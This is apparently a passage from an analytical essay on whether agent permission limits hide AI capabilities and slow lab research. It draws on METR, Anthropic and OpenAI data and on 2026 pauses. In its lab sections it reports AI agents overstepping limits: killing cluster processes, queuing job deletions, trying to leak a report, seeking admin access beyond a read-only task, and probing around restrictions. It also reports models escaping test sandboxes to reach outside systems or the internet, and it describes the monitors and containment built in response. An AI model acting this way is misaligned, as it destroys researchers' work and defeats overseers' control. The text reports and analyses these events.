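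In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a set of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

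The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were consistently off by as much as individual testers differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so the true value behind an estimate of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

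If the length of tasks that agents can manage doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. Someone who last tried an agent in December 2025 would badly underrate today's agents, even if the one they tried was unrestricted.

Specialists underestimate agents too. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours, or about a working week. By early March, Cotra thought this prediction was much too conservative. Cotra now works at METR and had plenty of access to agents, so people can guess too low even without tight limits.

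METR's November results also give some support to people who think power users overrate agents. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a likely reason: developers train models by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that works best when software can check the answer. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

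Someone whose agent has just written a week's worth of code therefore has little reason to trust it to decide what to build. Even within coding, METR found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests do. A power user who checks only that the program runs is using the more lenient standard.

### Heavy and typical users

OpenAI calls the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them "capability overhang". Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the idea kept coming up at the Davos meeting in January (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures the gap by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working through a problem. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three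 times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the typical subscriber.

The Plus subscribers all had the same access to reasoning models and tools, so an employer's settings are unlikely to explain the sevenfold difference. People can use AI very unequally even when nobody restricts them.

The median subscriber may not be missing anything, either. Reasoning tokens measure how much reasoning the model did, not whether the answer was useful, and someone who needs a recipe has no use for an hour of reasoning. Willison (2026) quotes the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who suspects that talk of a capability gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product lacks a clear market. Evans argues that many people can't think of anything to do with it on an average day. If he is right, they may have a fairly accurate view of what AI can do for them.

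Firms differ as much as individuals do. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) ranks business customers by how much text OpenAI's models generate per active user. In January the top tenth generated 2.6 times as much as typical firms, and by June 8.3 times as much. In the top tenth, 21% of active users used plugins in a given week, compared with 9% at typical firms. Plugins can connect an agent to a company's data and let it take actions there, so broader access may go with heavier use. But OpenAI did not report what each firm allowed, and typical firms may have had less to connect or fewer people who knew how to connect it.

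OpenAI found that six months after a firm adopted ChatGPT, early-career employees were sending 13 more messages a week than executives. If the same is true of agents, the executives who approve a firm's limits have less practice with the tools than the people they restrict. Low expectations of agents could then cause tight limits as well as result from them.

### Do wider permissions produce more work?

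If limits hide much of what agents can do, loosening them should visibly improve results. Anthropic's figure of 25% more pull requests for business users of auto mode fits this prediction best. But Anthropic describes no control group, and early adopters may already have been more productive.

That difference can be large. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers who adopted AI tools early were already producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests before they adopted them.

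He and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each of 802 developers at a business software company with their own earlier record. The company put no limit on what its developers could spend on AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise.

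Developers' own use of AI accounts for only part of the doubling. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that a developer's own use raised output by about 46%. Output rose only about 12% immediately after someone started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as people used it more. Developers chose when to start and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

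The study didn't record permission settings. Anthropic's data show that people approve fewer actions by hand as they become more experienced, so letting agents do more may explain some of the gain that came with use. Practice at writing requests could explain it equally well.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) come closer to comparing degrees of autonomy. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. They measured coding activity in commits, which are saved bundles of changes. Tools that complete the line a developer is typing raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone until the task is finished brought it to 180%.

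Going from a 140% increase to a 180% increase means about 17% more commits (2.8 divided by 2.4). This is a rough estimate of what more autonomy adds, but it also includes the effects of differences other than permissions. The more autonomous agents typically run on a remote machine, so a developer can start one and keep working. The developers who adopted them may also have had more tasks suited to these agents.

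### Bottlenecks after the code

Finished software increases much less than code does. Demirer and colleagues estimate that, with all three kinds of tool, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and made 2.5 times as many pull requests, but published only 1.3 times as many releases. New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them.

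Their explanation is that people still do much of the work after the code exists, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows the effect. Let *A* be the amount of code that reaches a stage and *H* the human effort available there, both starting at 1. If the two are equally important, the stage's output *Y* is given by

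1/*Y*³ = ½ (1/*A*³ + 1/*H*³).

If the amount of code rises to 2.8 times its original level and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. If human effort doubles alongside the 2.8-fold increase in code, output rises by 127%.

Turning off permission prompts mostly increases *A*. A firm whose reviewers are already busy would therefore gain little from it, and its managers might conclude that agents are overrated. A hobbyist with no reviewers sees all the extra code and might conclude that agents have made programming many times faster. Each would be right about what they saw but mistaken to apply it to the other's work.

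The company in He and colleagues' study ran into this bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by turning to automatic review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed at all fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Late in the study, the company also began to let software approve some changes.

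Human review before a change takes effect is one of the main limits firms place on agents, and this company relaxed it to keep up. The share of changes that were reversed stayed stable, which is some reassurance that quality did not collapse, but this measure would not reveal code that works today and is hard to maintain next year. The review rule may have limited output more than any permission prompt did, but it may also have been worth keeping.

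### Other reasons why firms see less

Employees and power users differ in more than their permissions. A typical employee may also use an older model, have a smaller budget and less practice, and work on an older codebase. Anyone who attributes the whole difference in results to the firm's limits will overestimate the effect of those limits.

Older or simpler products probably explain much of the general public's low opinion. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) reports that nearly half of American adults use AI chatbots, mostly to look up basic information. OpenAI counts just over 50 million paying subscribers among ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users, and only some of those subscribers run coding agents. Most people have therefore never seen an agent work, with or without limits. He et al. found no clear extra gain for AI users after any of three model releases, but too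 few developers were still working without AI for this to be a good test.

Budgets limit how long employees can run agents, because long runs are expensive. At He and colleagues' company, average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 the following April. Latent Space puts the cost of a two-day GPT-6 job at $100, so a developer running these jobs back to back would spend about $1,000 a month. An employee with a $50 allowance could not do this, whatever the permission settings. Newport expects the problem to get worse as the leading AI companies stop subsidising the cost of computing.

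The best evidence on skill comes from Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Anthropic used a model to rate, from each transcript, how well the user understood the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert, and to judge whether the session succeeded. A success counted as "verified" only if there was hard evidence, such as a passing test. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without writing any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

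These rates compare sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and the user's broad type of occupation. That rules out the simplest objection, that experts just pick easier tasks. But the rating of expertise and much of the evidence of success came from the same transcript. When an expert confirms that the result is correct, the session looks both more expert and more successful.

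Understanding the task mattered more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Practice with the tool also seems to help. Axios' *America's next class war* (2026) describes another Anthropic study of over a million conversations, in which experienced users got better results than newcomers. Differences in their tasks, countries and choice of model did not explain the gap.

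Neither study controlled for permission settings. Experienced users tend to have looser settings, so some of the success attributed to their experience could come from the agent's freedom, and vice versa. Adjusting for such overlaps made a large difference in the expertise study. An expert's prompt set off 2.4 times as many actions as a novice's, but after Anthropic adjusted for the type of work, its value and several other factors, each step up the expertise scale added only 9%, or about 41% over four steps.

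Differences between codebases are the strongest evidence that power users overrate agents. At He and colleagues' company, AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. The employer and the budget were the same for both. AI's multiplier on output would therefore be about 29% larger in the newer code (1.44 divided by 1.12), which is more than the whole difference Anthropic reports for auto mode. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Either way, someone who tries an agent on a new personal project is testing it on the kind of code where it does best.

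METR similarly warns that its own test tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while most jobs depend on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and other people. It compares an eight-hour task to a day's work by a new hire, not by someone who already knows the project.

### An experiment that could settle it

A firm could isolate the effect of permissions by randomly varying how much freedom the agent has while keeping the developers, model, budget and pool of tasks the same. It might take several hundred real tasks from its backlog and have a computer randomly assign each one to Manual mode, auto mode or bypass mode. Each task would run in an identical, disposable copy of the firm's systems, so even bypass mode could not damage anything real.

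Reviewers who didn't know which mode the agent had used would then decide whether each result was good enough to use. The firm would record how long the task took, how much of the developer's time it needed, and what damage the agent did to the copy. It could repeat the experiment with old and new code to see whether freedom helps more with one than the other.

To measure beliefs, the firm would randomly assign each developer to one mode for several weeks, then ask them to predict how often an agent with full freedom would succeed at a fresh set of tasks. It would run the agent on those tasks and compare the results with their predictions. If only the developers who had worked in Manual mode guessed too low, limits would be causing people to underrate agents. If developers who had used bypass mode on new code guessed too high about old code, that would confirm the opposite claim.

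Testing the effect on success rates is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, the firm would need nearly 400 tasks in each mode, assuming independent results. Measuring the effect on the number of pull requests would take far more people. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, which gave a random subset of developers an assistant that suggests code as they type. Developers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, but even with 4,867 developers, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 6% to 46%. The trials tested access to a tool, not permissions, but they show that some large firms are willing to assign AI tools at random.

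A few studies have varied the limits on agents. Agents succeeded as often with Zhong and colleagues' protective file system as without it, which suggests that a well-designed limit need not reduce what an agent achieves. But the tasks were routine, so the result is weak evidence about overnight work. In separate approval experiments, Yan and Anthropic measured what participants blocked but didn't ask them afterwards what they thought an agent could do.

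## Do limits slow the automation of AI research inside the labs?

Overnight work matters a great deal to AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, because an agent that runs experiments while its users sleep could speed up the research behind the next model, which could then do even more of the research. The argument that stricter limits slow this process has three premises: labs give agents a large part of their own research; limits make those agents wait for people, or do without data, tools or computing power they could use; and this slows the research as a whole, because nothing else fills the lost time.

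A lab can restrict the agents its staff use, which affects their current research. It can also restrict a model still in training, which delays the better agents staff would use in a few months. OpenAI did both in 2026, and its experience is the best available test of the argument.

### How freely labs use agents

Anthropic gives its own employees' agents a lot of freedom. Anthropic says auto mode is the default for all internal use of Claude Code, and it wrongly blocks so few ordinary actions that it should seldom delay anyone. Employees had begun to intervene less before auto mode existed, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If each intervention delayed the agent by ten minutes, the drop of 2.1 interventions per session in late 2025 saved 21 minutes per session. These figures cover Anthropic's internal users in general, not only its researchers.

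Security rules are unlikely to explain most of the interventions that remained. Anthropic classified 500,000 interruptions by Claude Code users in general by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, people wanted to take the next step themselves, such as deploying the software, and this is the only common reason that a limit on the agent might explain. If Anthropic's researchers behave like other users, they would still have to step in nearly as often if the company dropped every limit.

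OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon.

None of these accounts includes the share of research that agents do, and it can't be worked out from the other figures. For example, success on hard coding tasks could double at a lab where people still choose every experiment. METR found that recent agents can finish a week's worth of human work but could not design a single useful AI evaluation, which suggests that labs can delegate much more of the coding than of the decisions about what to study. The first premise is probably true of coding, but nobody outside the labs can tell how much of the research effort is coding.

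### When a limit saves research time

Limits can also prevent delays, which the argument leaves out. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, the chips that labs use to train models. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

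How much time this saved depends on when the jobs had last saved their progress. Suppose they were using 400 GPUs and had last saved two days earlier. The deletion would have wasted 19,200 GPU-hours. If they saved every hour, it would have wasted at most 400 GPU-hours, plus the time needed to restart everything, provided the deletion left the saved copies intact. Even the smaller loss would outweigh many needless blocks, since each one usually delays an agent only until it finds another route.

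Anthropic gives two more examples from its own offices. In one, Claude responded to a failed upload by trying to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, it tried to get full administrative control of a cloud account when the task was to set up read-only access to billing. Neither accident would have wasted much computing time, but a leaked report or an exposed account might have forced a lab to stop work to investigate.

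Anthropic chose these cases for an article promoting auto mode, so they don't show how often a block saves time. A fair account would also count the experiments that auto mode delayed needlessly. Still, it's not obvious in advance whether limits slow research or speed it up, because an agent with wide access to a research cluster can destroy a great deal of researchers' work.

### OpenAI's pauses

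OpenAI's first pause in 2026 affected agents that its staff used. The long-running model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, and it often kept looking for a way around a restriction where earlier models would have stopped. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

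By July 20, OpenAI had restored limited access and had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards for several weeks. It made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less often, which it says has not weakened the protection. This fits the second premise, since the limit interrupted research and OpenAI considered the interruptions worth reducing.

In July, models that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then examined the remaining work case by case.

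OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader slowdown on August 18. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the models' behaviour.

Another reason, besides the escape, was that OpenAI had concluded its unreleased model Astra might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI had committed in its safety policy to pause development at that level of capability. The company told reporters that the Hugging Face incident had made the new safeguards more urgent, but that they were not a direct reaction to it.

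A second failure led to a wider halt. On September 20, an agent in a training run reached the public internet, although OpenAI had set up the run to use a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The halt ended on October 1. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, so the halt had also affected staff.

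| Time in 2026 | Models in training or testing | Agents that staff use |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 20 | No pause announced | OpenAI paused access to the long-running model, then restored it in part |
| July, after the escape | OpenAI stopped runs that could execute code or might reach the internet, then restored them in stages | Research agents in the same clusters may have stopped too |
| August | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release; largest run on hold | Monitoring of all use of Astra with tools |
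| September 20 to October 1 | No training or evaluation of the most capable models | No use of those models with tools |
| After the halt | No live internet access in frontier training | A review before staff can use a new model |

The rules in the last row are permanent and may matter more than the pauses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI can also stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

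OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a lab should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those used in other safety-critical industries, meaning a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration. Its safety case for the September run wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

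Losing live internet access probably hinders automated research less than it seems to. A stored copy of the web goes out of date and someone has to maintain it, but every attempt at a task uses the same pages, which makes the results easier to compare. Good containment may even let a lab leave a training run unattended for longer, much as a sandbox lets a coding agent run without permission prompts.

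### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said in August that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the inference it covers. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the extra computing.

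If a lab has a fixed number of chips and monitors everything they run, a 20% overhead reduces the work they can do by about 17% (1/1.2 ≈ 0.83). If the monitored inference uses only half of the chips, the loss is about 9%. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, because the model must attempt each task many times, so the true loss could be substantial. OpenAI adds that the overhead varies widely between kinds of work.

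The pauses lasted two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September, a total of 25 days, or about 7% of a year. As a rough estimate, if one lab made no progress at all for 25 days while a rival kept to METR's trend, in which task lengths double every 3.6 months, the rival's agents would end up able to handle tasks about 17% longer.

OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August, and its September halt covered only the most capable models. The delay could still exceed 25 days, though. When OpenAI announced the end of the two-week pause, it said that a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and its largest run had no start date.

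The delay to Astra's release seems to have been modest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the decision on August 7, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun releasing the model by September 8. OpenAI had not previously announced a release date, so outsiders can't calculate the exact delay.

The monitoring rules could cause further interruptions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something suspicious. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. How much this slows research depends on how often false alarms occur, which OpenAI has not reported.

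### How waiting limits the speed-up

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If agents do a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the total speed-up is

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

Suppose agents do 80% of a research project ten times faster, and the other 20% still waits on people. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 28, with eight for the agents' part and 20 for the rest, so the speed-up is about 3.6 times. If only 10% waits on people, the project takes 19 hours and the speed-up is about 5.3 times.

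| Share of the work that waits on people | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Waiting holds a project back more as agents get faster. Cutting the waiting share from 20% to 10% makes the project about 47% faster if agents work at ten times human speed, and about 91% faster if they work at 100 times. A lab may therefore barely notice an approval rule this year and find the same rule a serious obstacle next year.

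But people do more in a research project than approve an agent's actions. Suppose that 15 of the 20 human hours go into choosing experiments and interpreting results, and only five into sign-offs that a security policy requires. Removing the sign-offs would shorten the project from 28 hours to 23, or by 18%, which is much less than removing all 20 human hours would save. The same sign-offs took only 5% of the time when people did everything themselves.

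The formula also assumes that each step must wait for the one before it. A researcher can work on one project while another waits, but this doesn't help if the projects depend on each other. For example, if a lab needs the results of one comparison to choose its next training method, a day's wait for approval delays everything that follows.

The same arithmetic can compare limits on staff with limits on training. Suppose agents make a lab's research 3.6 times faster. If all of them stop for 11 days, research falls back to human speed and the lab loses almost eight days of work. If staff can switch to an older model that still makes them three times faster, the lab loses less than two days. OpenAI's September halt applied only to its most capable models, so the smaller loss is probably closer to what happened, if staff still had older models.

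If the lab keeps its current agents but gets the next model 25 days late, and that model would have raised the speed-up from 3.6 to 4, the lab loses two and a half days of work at the new pace. Each day of delay sets the lab back much less than a day without the agents that researchers already rely on, unless the new model is a very large improvement.

### Computing power and human judgement

Labs also have to run their experiments, and a faster agent doesn't make a training run finish sooner. A 100-hour project might involve 40 hours of coding and analysis, 40 hours of running experiments on GPUs, 15 hours of human judgement and five hours of sign-offs. If agents did the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project would take 64 hours, making it only about 1.6 times as fast overall. Removing the sign-offs would save five of those 64 hours, or about 8%.

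In this example, a limit that uses computing power delays the project more than one that uses people's time. If monitoring makes every experiment take 20% longer, it adds eight hours to the project, while the sign-offs add five. A lab that wanted to speed up its research might do better to reduce the computing power its monitoring uses than to remove its approval rules. OpenAI's design already tries to save computing power by checking everything with simple detectors and passing only possible problems to investigators that use more of it.

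When computing power is scarce, a pause also sets research back less than its length suggests, because the chips reserved for the halted run can do other work. OpenAI did smaller training runs and tests while its largest run was delayed. The time is completely lost only if the chips sit idle or the other work is worthless.

A lab would have to limit its agents' use of chips even if it had no security policy. Agents that can start experiments freely will soon propose more than the cluster can run, and someone must then choose which to run. That choice requires judgement, which METR's results suggest agents still lack. The software company that He and colleagues studied had a similar problem when it produced more code changes than its reviewers could check.

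Approval rules slow research most when they take up the time of people whose judgement is scarce. In the example with 20 human hours per project, suppose one researcher supplies all those hours and works 40 hours a week. That researcher can handle two projects a week, or about 2.7 without the five hours of sign-offs, a third more. But if those five hours are spent waiting for a busy colleague to glance at a request, the researcher can work on other projects in the meantime and loses much less.

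The third premise is therefore true only when a limit uses something the lab is short of. Labs could find out how often this happens by logging, for each project, how long agents worked and how long they waited for approval, for chips, and for someone to decide what to do next. If waiting for approval took up only a small part of the total time, looser permissions would hardly speed up the research.

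### Limits that failed

OpenAI's worst delays came after its limits had failed. The models that reached Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, and the training run in September had reached an internet connection that OpenAI thought it had closed. Stronger containment might have avoided the resulting pauses, so it is misleading to attribute them simply to strict limits.

A permanent precaution that slowed all research by 2% would lose about seven days of work a year. If it had prevented both the two-week pause and the September halt, it would have saved up to 25 days. On these figures, OpenAI should have accepted any precaution that was certain to prevent both and slowed its work by less than about 7%. If a precaution had only an even chance of preventing both, the acceptable slowdown would be about half as large.

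In September, a month after the announcement, an agent found a gap in OpenAI's research environments even though the company had spent the summer strengthening them, which shows why certainty is too much to ask. OpenAI's policy also required it to respond to Astra's abilities, which stronger sandboxes would not have reduced, so part of the August pause had nothing to do with containment.

Agents may reduce the time and effort that precautions take. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its new containment, and how they found weaknesses that it needed to fix. If agents can find and repair such weaknesses faster than people can, automating research also shortens the pauses that research requires. The agents need considerable freedom to do this, which a lab can safely give them only inside an environment that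 reliably contains them.

### Who pays for the delay

Some people see delays like OpenAI's mainly as a penalty for being careful, because a lab that stops after an incident loses time while a rival that carries on after a similar one doesn't. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a company post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, made this case. They said the decision to pause put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab holding back on its own can lose ground.

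Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that they did not technically escape, because Anthropic had accidentally given them internet access. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic gave similar accounts of what went wrong, and both companies pointed to the reinforcement learning environments used to train their models. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web.

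Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but Axios reports that it rolled back the promise in February. OpenAI's own rule was therefore stricter than Anthropic's when Astra reached the critical level. This supports the view that a more careful policy leads to a longer delay, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was careless. Anthropic's incidents were different, and a lab has less reason to stop for two weeks if it can fix a mistaken network setting in an hour.

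Altman and Brockman also have a reason to argue that pausing alone puts a lab at a disadvantage, since this strengthens their case for other labs to accept common limits. OpenAI has published no estimate of the customers, revenue or research it lost to rivals. Its August announcement may have earned it some goodwill. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

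Others think some delay is worthwhile because it gives people time to improve oversight. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence, including the possibility that AI systems will repeatedly improve themselves. OpenAI quotes him in a policy statement that also promises to work towards international agreement on when development should slow or stop. For people who share his concern, the limits are partly meant to slow the automation of AI research.

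OpenAI's first pause provides some evidence for this view. The company tested the safeguards it built for the long-running model by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. The company was assessing its own work on incidents it already knew about, so the test can't show how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure. Still, OpenAI would not have had those safeguards without the incidents and the time to study them.

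Whether a delay improves safety also depends on which research it slows. Suppose a lab needs 12 more months to develop reliable oversight for a model that will arrive in 10. If a limit makes all of the lab's research take 25% longer, the model arrives after 12.5 months and the oversight after 15, so the gap grows from two months to two and a half. If the limit slows only the work on the model, the oversight is ready two weeks before the model arrives. A blanket restriction on agents could therefore lengthen the period without reliable oversight by slowing safety researchers as much as everyone else.

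OpenAI seems to have recognised this in August, when it moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. But the September halt stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models, presumably including some experiments that safety researchers needed.

A lab that slows down alone gains time only to prepare for its own models. Its rivals' models still arrive on the same schedule, or perhaps sooner if customers or researchers move to those rivals. Altman acknowledged the problem in August, when he wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026)). At the end of November, he and Brockman proposed that each lab prove its safeguards are adequate before its models pass an agreed level of ability.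 They have not yet specified that level or how a lab would prove its safeguards are adequate.
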